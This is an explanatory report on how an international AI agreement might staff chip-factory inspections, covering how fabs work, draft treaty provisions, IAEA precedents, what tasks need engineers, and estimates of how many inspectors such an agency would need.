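# Recruiting and training chip-factory inspectors for an international AI agreement

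## What chip inspectors would do and who would employ them

Compute verification means checking that states keep an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) by monitoring how companies make AI chips and what the chips' owners do with them. Inspectors can count chips, unlike training data or algorithms. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed agreements under which inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to the data centre that uses it. No such treaty exists yet, no agency employs chip-factory inspectors, and the people who know the factories best work for the companies that the inspectors would visit.

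### How a fab makes an AI chip

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Machines lay a thin film on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine, called a scanner, then projects part of the circuit pattern onto the resist. A developer washes away the parts that the light has altered, etching machines cut into the uncovered film, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, each of which has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and the whole process takes about three months. The finished wafer holds about sixty dies, or bare chips, of the size that large AI processors need. Other plants test the dies, cut the wafer apart and package each good die into a recognisable AI chip, alongside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast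 memory made in separate fabs.

The scanner limits how small the circuits can be, because light of a shorter wavelength draws finer lines. Companies in the Netherlands and Japan make deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which use wavelengths of 193 nanometres and up. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. It produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. The Dutch company ASML and its suppliers needed roughly two decades to make this reliable enough for a factory. Its Japanese rivals dropped out during that time, and ASML became the only maker. A fab without EUV can still draw some of these finer lines by exposing the same layer several times on a DUV scanner, as Chinese fabs do, so monitoring only EUV machines would miss some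 AI chips.

Two kinds of engineer know these machines well. A process engineer works for the fab, sets the manufacturing steps and, when the share of working chips drops, finds and corrects whichever of the several hundred steps has drifted. A field service engineer works for the machine's maker at the customer's fab, installing scanners, replacing worn parts and repairing faults. As inspectors, process engineers would probably be better at telling from the settings and masks what a production line is making, and field service engineers at telling whether a scanner has done more work than its log shows.

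### Why the proposals reach back to the factory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a violator could use many small data centres that are hard to find, while the chips all come from a narrow supply chain. Tracking needs a starting count, which inspectors can get from declarations and visits to existing data centres, or by watching the fabs. The count is of little use if somebody is making chips in secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, and suggest tracking specialised equipment such as EUV scanners to find every relevant fab.

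The most detailed treaty text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The institute's researchers expect AI far beyond human ability to cause human extinction if companies build it by present methods. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of such AI. Article VI would have a Coalition Technical Body coordinate monitoring of every plant that makes AI chips or might be making them. Monitoring would run from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until the chip is installed in a declared cluster, which the draft defines as any set of linked chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors.

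Members could sell each other AI chips with a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need consensus on an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. The rule for equipment is stricter because a chip ages within a few years, while a fab keeps producing new ones. The council could also cap yearly production. AI chip production would stop wherever monitoring is not feasible or not yet in place. So if monitoring depends on people, a fab without inspectors would not be allowed to make AI chips, and a technical body that could not hire enough inspectors would have to either leave production lines idle or loosen its standard for acceptable monitoring.

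The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves the monitoring methods, and the exact definitions of an AI chip and a production facility, to an annex that has yet to be written. Judging from the duties it sets out, inspectors would probably count the wafers entering and leaving, check the scanners on the factory floor against a register, maintain cameras and seals, and monitor the shipment of dies to the packaging plant. Article VIII adds a harder task because it restricts research into better fabrication of AI chips. Process engineers improve their steps all the time, so someone who understands the work would have to judge where routine tuning ends and restricted research begins.

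Recognising an AI chip may also be harder in the fab than later on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a chip's outward appearance reveals little about its function, but they expect inspectors to tell AI chips from phone chips easily by their large memory and their circuits for matrix multiplication. However, the memory is joined to the die only at packaging. Inside the fab, an inspector sees only a patterned wafer, and needs the design files, the masks or the training to recognise the chip by sight.

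Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna as evidence that inspectors can follow a complicated supply chain. The IAEA's safeguards are measures for checking that states do not divert nuclear material and facilities to weapons. Its inspectors visit reactors, fuel plants and storage sites, compare the operator's records with the material on site, take measurements and samples, and check the seals and surveillance cameras in place since the last visit.

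Harack and colleagues expect human inspectors to be useful for AI too, but hard to scale, because the world already has millions of AI chips and frequent full inspections of them all would be infeasible. They would send people to confirm a data centre's hardware at the start, to recheck small parts of it after maintenance or a challenge, and to make random checks, which they think a reasonable number of inspectors could manage. Their proposal concerns data centres, and there are far fewer fabs. Scher and colleagues say that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips for AI, and that probably only two or three plants run the process that most AI chips use.

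Secrecy is a bigger obstacle at a fab than at a data centre, where a visitor sees racks and cables and learns little of value. The leading chipmakers owe part of their lead to trade secrets, and Harack and colleagues predict intense resistance from the firms and their governments to any mutual checking of how the most advanced chips are made. How much resistance inspectors would meet depends on their task. Counting wafers and sealing boxes exposes far less than confirming that a chip contains no hidden circuits. Inspectors would have to check for hidden circuits before the chip is finished, because nobody knows how to examine tens of billions of transistors without destroying the chip.

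Technology could in time take over some of the inspectors' work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that those a treaty would need most, such as meters built into the chip, are the least mature. One estimate Ansari cites is that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Monitoring is practicable only because chipmaking is concentrated in a few firms, and that concentration is weakening. An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore depend on human inspectors.

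Governments have not taken up any of these plans. In April 2026, Ansari placed the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, and diplomacy that autumn dealt with other matters. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A new dialogue in Shenzhen was to add shared testing methods and a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nine days later,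 neither government had explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The terms that officials have described include no inspections of fabs or anything else. Washington also tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

### Whose payroll

If the two governments agreed, they would have to decide who employs the inspectors before recruiting any. States can send their own officials to inspect one another, give the work to an agency that already has inspectors, or create a new agency. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares these models and comes from a two-day research sprint in April 2026. It uses a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33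 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time.

These figures show what negotiators chose, which may not be what worked best. The bilateral treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues mention by name are all between Washington and Moscow, so the 95% may reflect one long rivalry more than a general rule. Even among multilateral treaties, institutional inspectors accounted for just under half of cases. Still, an AI agreement would probably begin with two rival powers, which have nearly always wanted to use their own inspectors.

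Thirty American inspectors, for example, lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. They were there under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty's protocol let inspectors weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, though by Scher and colleagues' account they could not enter the plant. The work required patience and careful procedure but not the ability to build a missile, and the United States could find its inspectors among its own military and contractors.

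A guard at the gate would be less useful at a fab, because one person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers. At sixty large dies per wafer, a carrier holds some 1,500 dies, minus the defective ones. That is far more than the 16 H100s above which the draft agreement requires states to declare a cluster. An inspector also can't identify the chips by weighing the carrier. A chip version of the Votkinsk inspections would therefore need people or cameras inside the fab, and some of the people would have to understand what they were looking at.

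A government that recruits its own inspectors need not balance nationalities, and it can vet candidates as it vets its other officials. But it can draw only on engineers it trusts, which mostly means its own citizens. China has plenty of process engineers, but export controls have kept EUV scanners out of its fabs, so any Chinese inspector with EUV experience would most likely have gained it abroad. Taiwan is a worse problem, because Beijing claims the island and most of TSMC's advanced fabs are there. If each party sent its own inspectors, Chinese government employees would be asking to enter those fabs. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and they propose something similar for chips. However, the nuclear arrangement uses the staff of an international agency, while the draft agreement relies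 mainly on states' own inspectors. Under Article X, the parties inspect with "their own capabilities" while the technical body sets standards and collects declarations. The commentary also refers to the technical body's own inspectors, so even the draft leaves partly open who would employ them.

There is a strong precedent for giving the work to an existing agency. The IAEA was eleven years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave it the job of inspecting the treaty's members. Such an agency already has a payroll, legal immunities for travelling staff and a record of writing reports that governments accept, but it has no fab engineers. Borrowed nuclear inspectors could serve as generalists, who follow set procedures for counting and sealing and have no experience of chipmaking, but the agency would still have to recruit specialists from the chip industry. Lending inspectors would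 also take staff from the IAEA, which already carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against giving the IAEA this work.

One proposal is to create a new organisation modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which has about a hundred inspectors. Most monitoring would be remote. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, and would also visit sites where the data look odd or a member requests an inspection. This is consistent with past practice, in which inspectors working for institutions have used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. Relying on remote monitoring would also mean hiring more technicians to handle sensors and data, and fewer inspectors stationed at factories.

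One argument for an international inspection agency is that hundreds of states cannot easily organise hundreds of mutual inspections. This argument is weaker for fabs than for AI in general, because only a handful of states have advanced fabs. The better argument is that specialists are scarce. If states inspect one another, each needs its own EUV specialists, whereas an agency can send the same few to Taiwan one month and Arizona the next. However, a new agency starts with no staff and has to hire all of those specialists away from industry.

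Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable. They describe another option, indirect verification, in which a national regulator inspects the plants and outsiders check the regulator. Inspected states tend to like this because it keeps foreigners away from their secrets, but the states doing the checking get less reliable information. It would make recruitment easiest, since Taiwanese or South Korean officials could hire local engineers in their own language and the international body could stay small. The United States and China seem unlikely to accept it for each other's fabs. A mixture seems more likely, in which the two countries would inspect each other's plants with their own people and an international agency's staff would cover Taiwan and the remaining countries. The United States, China and the agency would then be competing for the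 same few engineers.

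## Deciding what an inspector must know

How many engineers an inspection agency must recruit from this small pool depends on how much of a fab inspection only an engineer can do. Most of the work is counting and comparing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists measures that a treaty might use at advanced fabs: accounting reports on chips and chipmaking machines, searches for undeclared machines, checks for tampering, comparison of the building with its declared design, monitoring of what enters and leaves the site, and instruments on the production line. The agency needs an engineer when a count doesn't match and someone has to judge whether the fab's explanation is true.

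The table divides an inspection into seven tasks. Specialists here are inspectors with years of fab or lithography experience, and generalists are all other inspectors. The last column is a judgement based on what each task involves.

| Task | Knowledge required | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Match scanners to the declared list | Where to find serial numbers; signs of tampering | Generalist |
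| Check seals and cameras | The agency's own equipment | Generalist on site; headquarters staff review the images |
| Compare the layout with the declared design | How to read a floor plan; how many machines of each kind a fab needs | Specialist checks the plan at headquarters; generalist checks the building |
| Read machine logs for wafers exposed | The log's format; ways to falsify it | Generalist copies the count; specialist investigates gaps |
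| Judge whether declared output fits the machines | Real speeds, repair times and error rates | Headquarters staff do the arithmetic; specialist weighs the explanations |
| Tell AI chips from others | Die sizes and memory stacks; masks and design files | Generalist sorts by size or packaging; specialist or laboratory examines the design |
| Question staff about an odd process step | How engineers build and correct a process | Specialist on site |

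### Machines, seals and floor plans

A generalist could learn in days to walk the factory floor with the declared list and find each scanner's serial number. But inspectors who only read labels are easy to fool. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the real servers had already left, so the inspectors were to see non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the credentials of everyone who receives them, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works.

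A scanner is the size of a bus and much harder to imitate than a server, so a cheating fab would more likely report a declared scanner as scrapped and keep running it in another building, or put its identity plate on an undeclared machine. A field service engineer could check whether the number in the machine's software matches the plate, and whether the serial numbers of the light source and other large modules match the maker's delivery records. Once an engineer has written down the procedure, a generalist could follow most of it. Inspectors also need a correct list of scanners, which headquarters staff could build from the sales records of the few companies that make them.

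Inspectors don't need to know about chips to use seals and cameras. These tools matter because, as Ansari points out, inspections take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. A fab might have seals on an idle scanner or on crates of finished dies, and an inspector would check that nobody had opened them. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a yearly report to its member states, describes a new type of seal that inspectors can verify on the spot, so fewer need to be sent back to Vienna. The agency's cameras, electronic seals and measuring systems worked in more than 99.9% of uses over the year to June 2025, and many of them send their data to headquarters. A chip agency could probably buy or adapt much of this equipment.

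Comparing the building with its declared design takes two kinds of knowledge. A generalist holding a floor plan can notice an extra machine or a missing wall. Someone who has run a fab can tell whether the plan itself makes sense. The plan might show more etching and coating machines than the declared scanners could keep busy, which would suggest that wafers are coming from scanners somewhere else. Or it might show power and cooling lines for a large laser under a spot where the fab has declared no EUV machine. A specialist could study the plan once at headquarters, when the state submits it, and mark the places where the generalists should look.

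### Telling AI chips from other chips

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Inspectors can start by sorting wafers roughly by die size. A wafer with about sixty large dies might hold AI processors, while a wafer of phone chips holds several hundred small ones, and a generalist can see the difference. However, server processors and network switches also use large dies, and a designer can split an AI processor into several smaller dies for a packaging plant to join. Counting dies would therefore do little more than help inspectors decide which wafers to ask about first.

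The masks are more informative. A mask is a plate that carries the circuit pattern for one layer of a chip, and each product has its own set. Generalists could match the code on each mask to a list of approved products. Confirming that the pattern belongs to the approved product requires a chip designer or software that can compare the two. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists a closely related task as an open research problem, which is checking whether a scan of a chip's physical layout matches the code that describes its design.

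Inspectors could also take sample chips for experts to examine. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes monitoring the world's chip production by working out performance from the design files or by taking finished chips apart. According to *From Talent Shortage to Workforce Excellence in the CHIPS Act Era* (2023), a laboratory can examine a packaged chip with tools such as optical microscopes, X-rays and electron microscopes, and can also cut through it. The experts who examine the chips need not be inspectors or enter a fab. Similarly, the IAEA sends the nuclear material its inspectors collect to its own laboratories and to others in a network of 26. Sampling a chip already on sale would also reveal little to competitors, because they can buy one and take it apart themselves.

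Once AI processors are packaged, a generalist could identify most of them by their memory stacks. But the packaging plant may be in another country, and wafers reach it weeks after the lithography scanner has patterned them. Inspectors who wait until then can't know whether every wafer that left the fab arrived.

### One scanner's output over a year

Judging whether a fab's declared output fits its machines is the task that depends most on experience. One exposure means one pass of one wafer through a scanner, for one layer. Suppose that the maker rates an EUV scanner at 200 wafers an hour, and that the machine is available for production 90% of the time. These figures and the ones below are illustrative, though the speed is realistic for a recent machine. A year has 8,760 hours, so the scanner could make

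200 × 8,760 × 0.90 = 1,576,800 exposures.

The fab declares 1,000,000 exposures, all on wafers for sale. The scanner could have done 576,800 more, or 37% of its capacity. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, that would be enough for 28,840 undeclared wafers, or about 1.7 million large dies, including defective ones. Anyone at headquarters could do this part of the analysis with a spreadsheet.

The fab's managers then give four reasons for the gap. The maker measured the rated speed with a standard dose of light, but the fab's layers need a higher dose, so the scanner averages 160 wafers an hour. Repairs took 500 hours more than planned. Rework accounted for 4% of exposures, because when a pattern came out blurred or misaligned, the fab stripped off the resist and exposed the wafer again. Another 10% of exposures were on test wafers, which the fab uses to check its machines and never sells.

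| Step in the calculation | Exposures |
|---|---|
| Rated speed, 90% availability | 1,576,800 |
| Average speed of 160 wafers an hour | 1,261,440 |
| 500 more hours of repairs | 1,181,440 |
| Minus 4% rework and 10% test wafers | 1,016,038 |
| Declared by the fab | 1,000,000 |

The remaining gap is 1.6% of the declaration, which short waits between batches could easily explain. But the arithmetic would look the same if one of the four reasons were partly false. If the true rework rate was 1% instead of 4%, for example, the other three percentage points would come to about 35,400 exposures on this one scanner, enough for some 1,770 wafers, or 106,000 large dies. An advanced fab has many scanners.

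A generalist has no basis for choosing between 1% and 4%. A process engineer would probably find 4% believable in a new process and suspicious in one that the fab has run for years. The engineer would also ask for the measurements behind each rework, since a fab normally strips a wafer only after a measuring machine has found a fault. The engineer could also check where the test wafers went next. Many test wafers skip most of the later steps, whereas hidden product wafers would need etching, new films and dozens more exposures, all of which would show up in the machines' logs.

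A field service engineer can assess the claimed repairs, knowing roughly how long it takes to replace a given mirror or laser part, and can compare the claimed downtime with the maker's deliveries of spares. The engineer might also check the light source's pulse count, which technicians use to tell when parts are wearing out. Too many pulses for the declared number of exposures at the declared dose would mean that one of those two declared figures is wrong.

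An agency could install its own wafer counter where wafers enter the scanner instead of relying on the fab's log. The counter would give the total but would not separate test wafers and rework from wafers for sale, so the agency would still need someone to judge the fab's explanation of which were which. That person would have to ask about doses and error rates, which are among the figures a leading chipmaker most wants to keep from its rivals.

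Questioning staff, the last task in the table, also depends on being able to follow up on answers. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews to help check claims about chip production. Baker and colleagues call interviews relatively simple and well precedented, but consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected. Technical knowledge makes lying harder. Suppose an inspector notices that some wafers pass through a DUV scanner twice for what looks like the same layer, and the shift manager says this is how the fab draws its finer lines. A generalist would write this down, but an engineer would know that the method usually needs a second mask and often an extra etching step, and would ask to see both.

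### How the IAEA divides the work

The IAEA does not expect most of its inspectors to have run a nuclear plant. Its *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), a vacancy notice for a mid-level professional grade, requires a bachelor's degree, at least five years of relevant experience and excellent English. The degree can be in physics, chemistry, engineering, information analysis or international relations, with a specialisation relevant to nuclear technology. Applicants must know something about the nuclear fuel cycle, but experience inside nuclear facilities is only desirable. Recruits train for six months before they start inspecting. They then audit accounts, collect samples, service cameras, calibrate instruments and check that buildings match their declared designs. They also review images and evaluate data in the office.

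A chip agency could set its entry requirements in much the same way. Its generalists could be physicists, chemists, auditors or engineers from other industries, with enough knowledge of chipmaking to follow what their hosts tell them. People from older fabs, which make simpler chips, would be better still, and they far outnumber EUV engineers.

The IAEA requires more experience from staff who handle discrepancies in the figures. Its *Senior Inspector(P5)* vacancy, which closed in May 2026, required ten years in the nuclear field and extensive experience planning and performing inspections. Senior inspectors coordinate efforts to resolve anomalies and guide junior staff's on-the-job training, but carry out only a limited number of inspections themselves.

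Uranium enrichment requires narrower expertise. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas through linked groups of centrifuges, called cascades, to raise the share of the isotope that fuels reactors and, at higher concentrations, bombs. The IAEA's *Senior Safeguards Technology Expert (Enrichment)* (2018) sought someone for the agency's Iran office who could assess a cascade's likely performance from the operator's declarations and who knew how an operator might rearrange the cascades to enrich further. In the scanner example, too, an outsider has to decide from a list of machines whether the declared output is believable.

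For a similar post at headquarters, the IAEA's *Senior Safeguards Analyst (Nuclear Fuel Cycle) (P5)* (2025) requires at least ten years' experience in enrichment programmes, including experience of starting up or operating a plant. The analyst does calculations on centrifuges and cascades, trains colleagues and helps inspectors plan their visits. The IAEA later re-opened the vacancy, so it may have found nobody suitable at first. An agency that depends on so few people can also lose them suddenly. In 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors whom the IAEA (2023) credited with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology".

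Specialists can write down some of their knowledge for others to use. Experts from thirteen countries and the European Commission helped the IAEA define a model of an undeclared nuclear facility, with standard times for processing roughly the amount of material needed for a bomb. They also specified the equipment, industry and knowledge a state would need to build and run such a facility. IAEA staff now use the model and new software to estimate how quickly each state could make material for a weapon, without calling the experts back for every case.

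A chip agency could ask a panel of engineers to define a model fab, a set of normal ranges for doses, repair times, and rates of rework and test wafers for each type of scanner and each generation of process. Generalists could then accept explanations that fit these ranges and refer the others to a specialist. In the example, they would look up whether 4% rework is normal for a process of that age. A fab that wanted to cheat would learn the ranges and stay inside them, and the panel would have to keep revising its figures because chipmakers often change their processes. Even so, a model fab would save specialists from answering the same simple questions at every site.

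### How far software can replace engineers

So far the IAEA has used AI mainly to reduce the time its staff spend on routine review. By mid-2025 it had authorised deep-learning software to analyse surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada, and had validated it for one in Japan. The IAEA reports that inspectors spend substantially less time on images as a result, but gives no figure. It has also authorised a partly autonomous robot that checks spent fuel in storage ponds, so staff need to spend less time there.

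These tools would mostly save time for a chip agency's generalists. Image review is also harder in a fab than in a nuclear store. Little moves in a store on most days, so any movement is worth checking, but a fab's carriers travel along overhead rails day and night. Software would have to compare camera footage with the fab's own transport log to find carriers that are in the wrong place.

Even when the IAEA's software sorts information, a person usually makes the decision. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the agency's database of news, trade announcements and scientific papers. Software collects new items twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and predicts how relevant each one is. Analysts then confirm or discard every item by hand, which takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day.

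In January 2025, the agency invited thirty outside experts to a workshop in Vienna to discuss going further. The agency's summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, concludes that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors" or recommend conclusions about whether a state is complying. Its reasoning is partly out of date, because it describes AI as producing patterns from data without reasoning, and by late 2026 the best models can work through long technical problems with little help. Given a scanner's log, its repair records and the fab's purchases of resist, such a model could probably make most of the comparisons in the example faster than an engineer. It could also make them for every scanner in the fab, while an engineer would have time for only a few.

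It is harder to know whether to trust the result. The IAEA had years of ordinary footage from facilities to use with its image software, but no inspectorate has a collection of fab logs in which somebody is known to have hidden production. An agency could create test cases by altering genuine logs, but it could not be sure that a real violator would use the same methods. If a fab falsified its log, repair records and purchase records consistently, software that checked only those files would find nothing wrong, and someone would have to open the machine or count the wafers. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the inspected company could use AI to fake video, so a camera could not fully replace that person.

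A fab would not want to send its process data to a model on an outside company's servers, and China and the United States would each have reason to distrust the other's models in their fabs. The IAEA keeps its office chatbot offline and on its own premises to protect its data. A chip agency could run an open model, whose weights both sides can examine, on a computer that never leaves the fab, and let inspectors take away only a list of discrepancies. The agency would still need specialists to set up the tests and to explain serious discrepancies to governments, which are unlikely to accept a model's output as sufficient grounds for accusing a state.

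With a model fab and good software, one specialist at headquarters might support generalists at several sites and travel only when an explanation looked doubtful. This works only if the specialist can see the relevant data from headquarters. If chipmakers insist that logs and process settings stay inside the fab, the specialist must go there to read them, and the agency will need more specialists for the same number of fabs.

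## Estimating how many inspectors are needed

An agency can estimate how many inspectors it needs by dividing the days of inspection an agreement would require each year by the days one inspector can spend in the field. Negotiators have not decided which fabs to cover or how often inspectors should visit them, so the amount of inspection is still a guess. There is better evidence on how much fieldwork one inspector can do, because the IAEA has published figures on its inspectors for years.

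### The IAEA's staff and workload

The IAEA had 8 safeguards staff in 1957, 56 in 1969 and 282 in 1979, according to *The IAEA and its Safeguards System* (Zahradnik 2011), a set of lecture slides from the agency's training section. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty account for much of the growth in the 1970s. By the end of 2008, the safeguards department had 564 professionals. Of these, 246 were approved inspectors in the divisions that carry out inspections, and another 108 worked in support divisions and could also go on inspections.

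The number of inspectors has grown little since then. An IAEA brochure (2020) gives it as around 275, and a later edition, published after mid-2024, gives it as over 275. The table compares the brochure's workload figures for 2018 with the 2023 figures in an IAEA fact sheet. A field activity can be an inspection, a check of a building against its declared design, or a short-notice visit to some other place.

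| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites under safeguards | 1,314 | 1,367 |
| Field activities | 3,011 | 3,136 |
| Days in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 |
| Facilities monitored remotely | 137 | 165 |
| Safeguards staff | 918, with contractors | 848 |
| Regular budget | €138.6 million | €162 million |
| Voluntary contributions | €18.9 million | €28 million |

Over those five years, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 11%, while days in the field grew by only 5%. Remote monitoring probably made up for some of the difference, but its effect on staffing may be modest. In 2010 the agency estimated that remote monitoring had saved about 277 inspector-days, which is a year's fieldwork for five or six people.

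The workload has stayed at about this level. The IAEA reports over 3,150 field activities at more than 1,380 sites in 2024. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives a figure of nearly 3,000 for 2025, in 191 states. The agency bought more than 2,800 satellite images in 2025, up from 1,768 in 2023. The calculations below use 2023, for which the fact sheet gives activities, days, staff and budget together.

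The number of inspectors depends on the budget as much as on the workload. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and strained budgets. The agency's regular budget pays for inspections, but improvements to equipment and methods increasingly depend on voluntary contributions from member states. A chip agency funded the same way could hire fewer inspectors because it expects new monitoring tools, then find that no government has paid for the tools.

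### How many days one inspector spends in the field

If 275 inspectors equally shared the 14,302 days spent in the field in 2023, each did 52 days. The same calculation for 2018 gives just under 50. The estimates below use 51 days, roughly a quarter of a working year. Inspectors spend the rest on training and office work.

This ratio is correct only if the IAEA counts each inspector's days separately. Massimo Aparo, the head of the safeguards department, told Nuclear Engineering International that inspectors spent over 14,000 "calendar days" at nuclear sites in 2023. That could mean 14,000 days of individual inspectors' time, or 14,000 days on which a team of any size was present. The agency also has a clearer measure, the person-day of inspection, which is one inspector with access to a facility on one day, for up to eight hours.

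The calendar days are most likely individual days as well. The IAEA counted 2,136 extra calendar days that inspectors spent in pandemic quarantine in 2021, and it makes little sense to count quarantine by the team. The average is also 4.6 days per activity (14,302 days over 3,136 activities), which would fit two inspectors who are each away for a little over two days. It seems too long for a whole team's stay, since the average includes brief visits to small stores and laboratories.

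If the agency did count a team's day only once, each inspector would have spent 104 days in the field in 2023 with teams of two, or 156 with teams of three. A chip agency whose inspectors could manage 104 days a year would need half as many inspectors as one whose inspectors managed 52.

The ratio could also be too high. In 2008 the 108 support staff were available for inspections. If a similar number still share the fieldwork, the 2023 total comes to about 37 days per person.

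Calendar days probably include travel and rest days, since an inspector who flies to Japan for a two-day inspection is away from the office for longer than two days. An agency that uses the figure of 51 should therefore include travel when it estimates the length of a visit, because counting only the days inside the fab would lead it to hire too few people.

### A formula and a worked example

The number of inspectors is

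fabs × visits a year × inspectors per visit × days per visit ÷ field days per inspector.

Suppose that an agreement covers 60 fabs, that each receives six visits a year, and that three inspectors are away for four days on each visit. All four numbers are assumptions. The agency would need

60 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 4,320 field days a year,

and 4,320 ÷ 51 is about 85 inspectors.

The number of fabs to inspect depends on the treaty. Sixty allows for the few plants that make most AI chips, other advanced logic fabs and some fabs that make high-bandwidth memory. Packaging plants would add to this total.

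A better argument for six visits follows the IAEA's practice of basing the frequency of inspections on how quickly a state could turn the material into a bomb. Zahradnik's slides give one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for material that needs more processing, such as natural uranium. In a fab, the corresponding period is the three months or so that a wafer spends in production. If inspectors come every two months, a secret batch that starts the day after they leave will still be on the production line when they return, but if they come every four months, it could start and finish between visits.

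A team of three could have one specialist and two generalists, so that one generalist can count or seal while the other keeps the record. A four-day visit would leave two or three days inside the fab after travel. Each fab would get 72 field days a year, far more than the IAEA's 2023 average of between 10 and 11 per site. But that average includes many sites with very little nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors spend far longer at enrichment plants, which are more like fabs.

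If each team has one specialist, specialists would work 60 × 6 × 4 = 1,440 field days, which would take about 28 people. They would be the hardest inspectors to recruit. If each team needed both a process engineer and a field service engineer, the agency would need about 56 specialists. If specialists could work mostly from headquarters and joined one visit in three, about nine could do the travelling, though the agency would need more for the headquarters work. The chipmakers' decision on whether process data may leave the fab could therefore change the number of specialists several-fold.

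Inspectors also need support staff. About one in three of the IAEA's safeguards staff is an inspector, so a chip agency with 85 inspectors might employ some 260 people. If the IAEA spent all of its regular budget and voluntary contributions for safeguards in 2023, each field day cost about €13,300. At that rate, the chip agency's 4,320 field days would cost about €57 million a year.

That figure is probably too low for the early years. The IAEA values the roughly 55,600 items in its safeguards equipment register at over €259 million. It built up this stock over decades, but a new agency would have to buy its seals, cameras and computers before the first inspection. Fab engineers may also cost more than nuclear inspectors.

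### Which assumptions matter most

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, a 10% error in any of the first four inputs changes the answer by 10%. The least certain inputs therefore matter most. The table changes one input at a time, keeping the others as in the example. The alternative values are also assumptions, except those for field days per inspector, which come from the two other readings of the IAEA's figures.

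| Input | In the example | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs | 60 | 10: 14 inspectors | 150: 212 inspectors |
| Visits a year | 6 | 4: 56 inspectors | 12: 169 inspectors |
| Inspectors per visit | 3 | 2: 56 inspectors | 5: 141 inspectors |
| Days per visit | 4 | 2: 42 inspectors | 6: 127 inspectors |
| Field days per inspector | 51 | 37: 117 inspectors | 104: 42 inspectors |

The number of fabs has the widest range by far. Ten would cover little more than the plants with the most advanced processes, while 150 would add packaging plants and many older fabs that could make weaker AI chips with DUV scanners. Negotiators will choose the number for political and technical reasons and may give little thought to staffing. But each fab they add requires another 1.4 inspectors at the example's rate, and about one specialist for every two fabs.

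The errors can also add up. Monthly visits would require 28 inspectors for ten fabs and about 424 for 150 sites. So 85 is a reasonable planning figure for a medium-sized agreement, but not a forecast.

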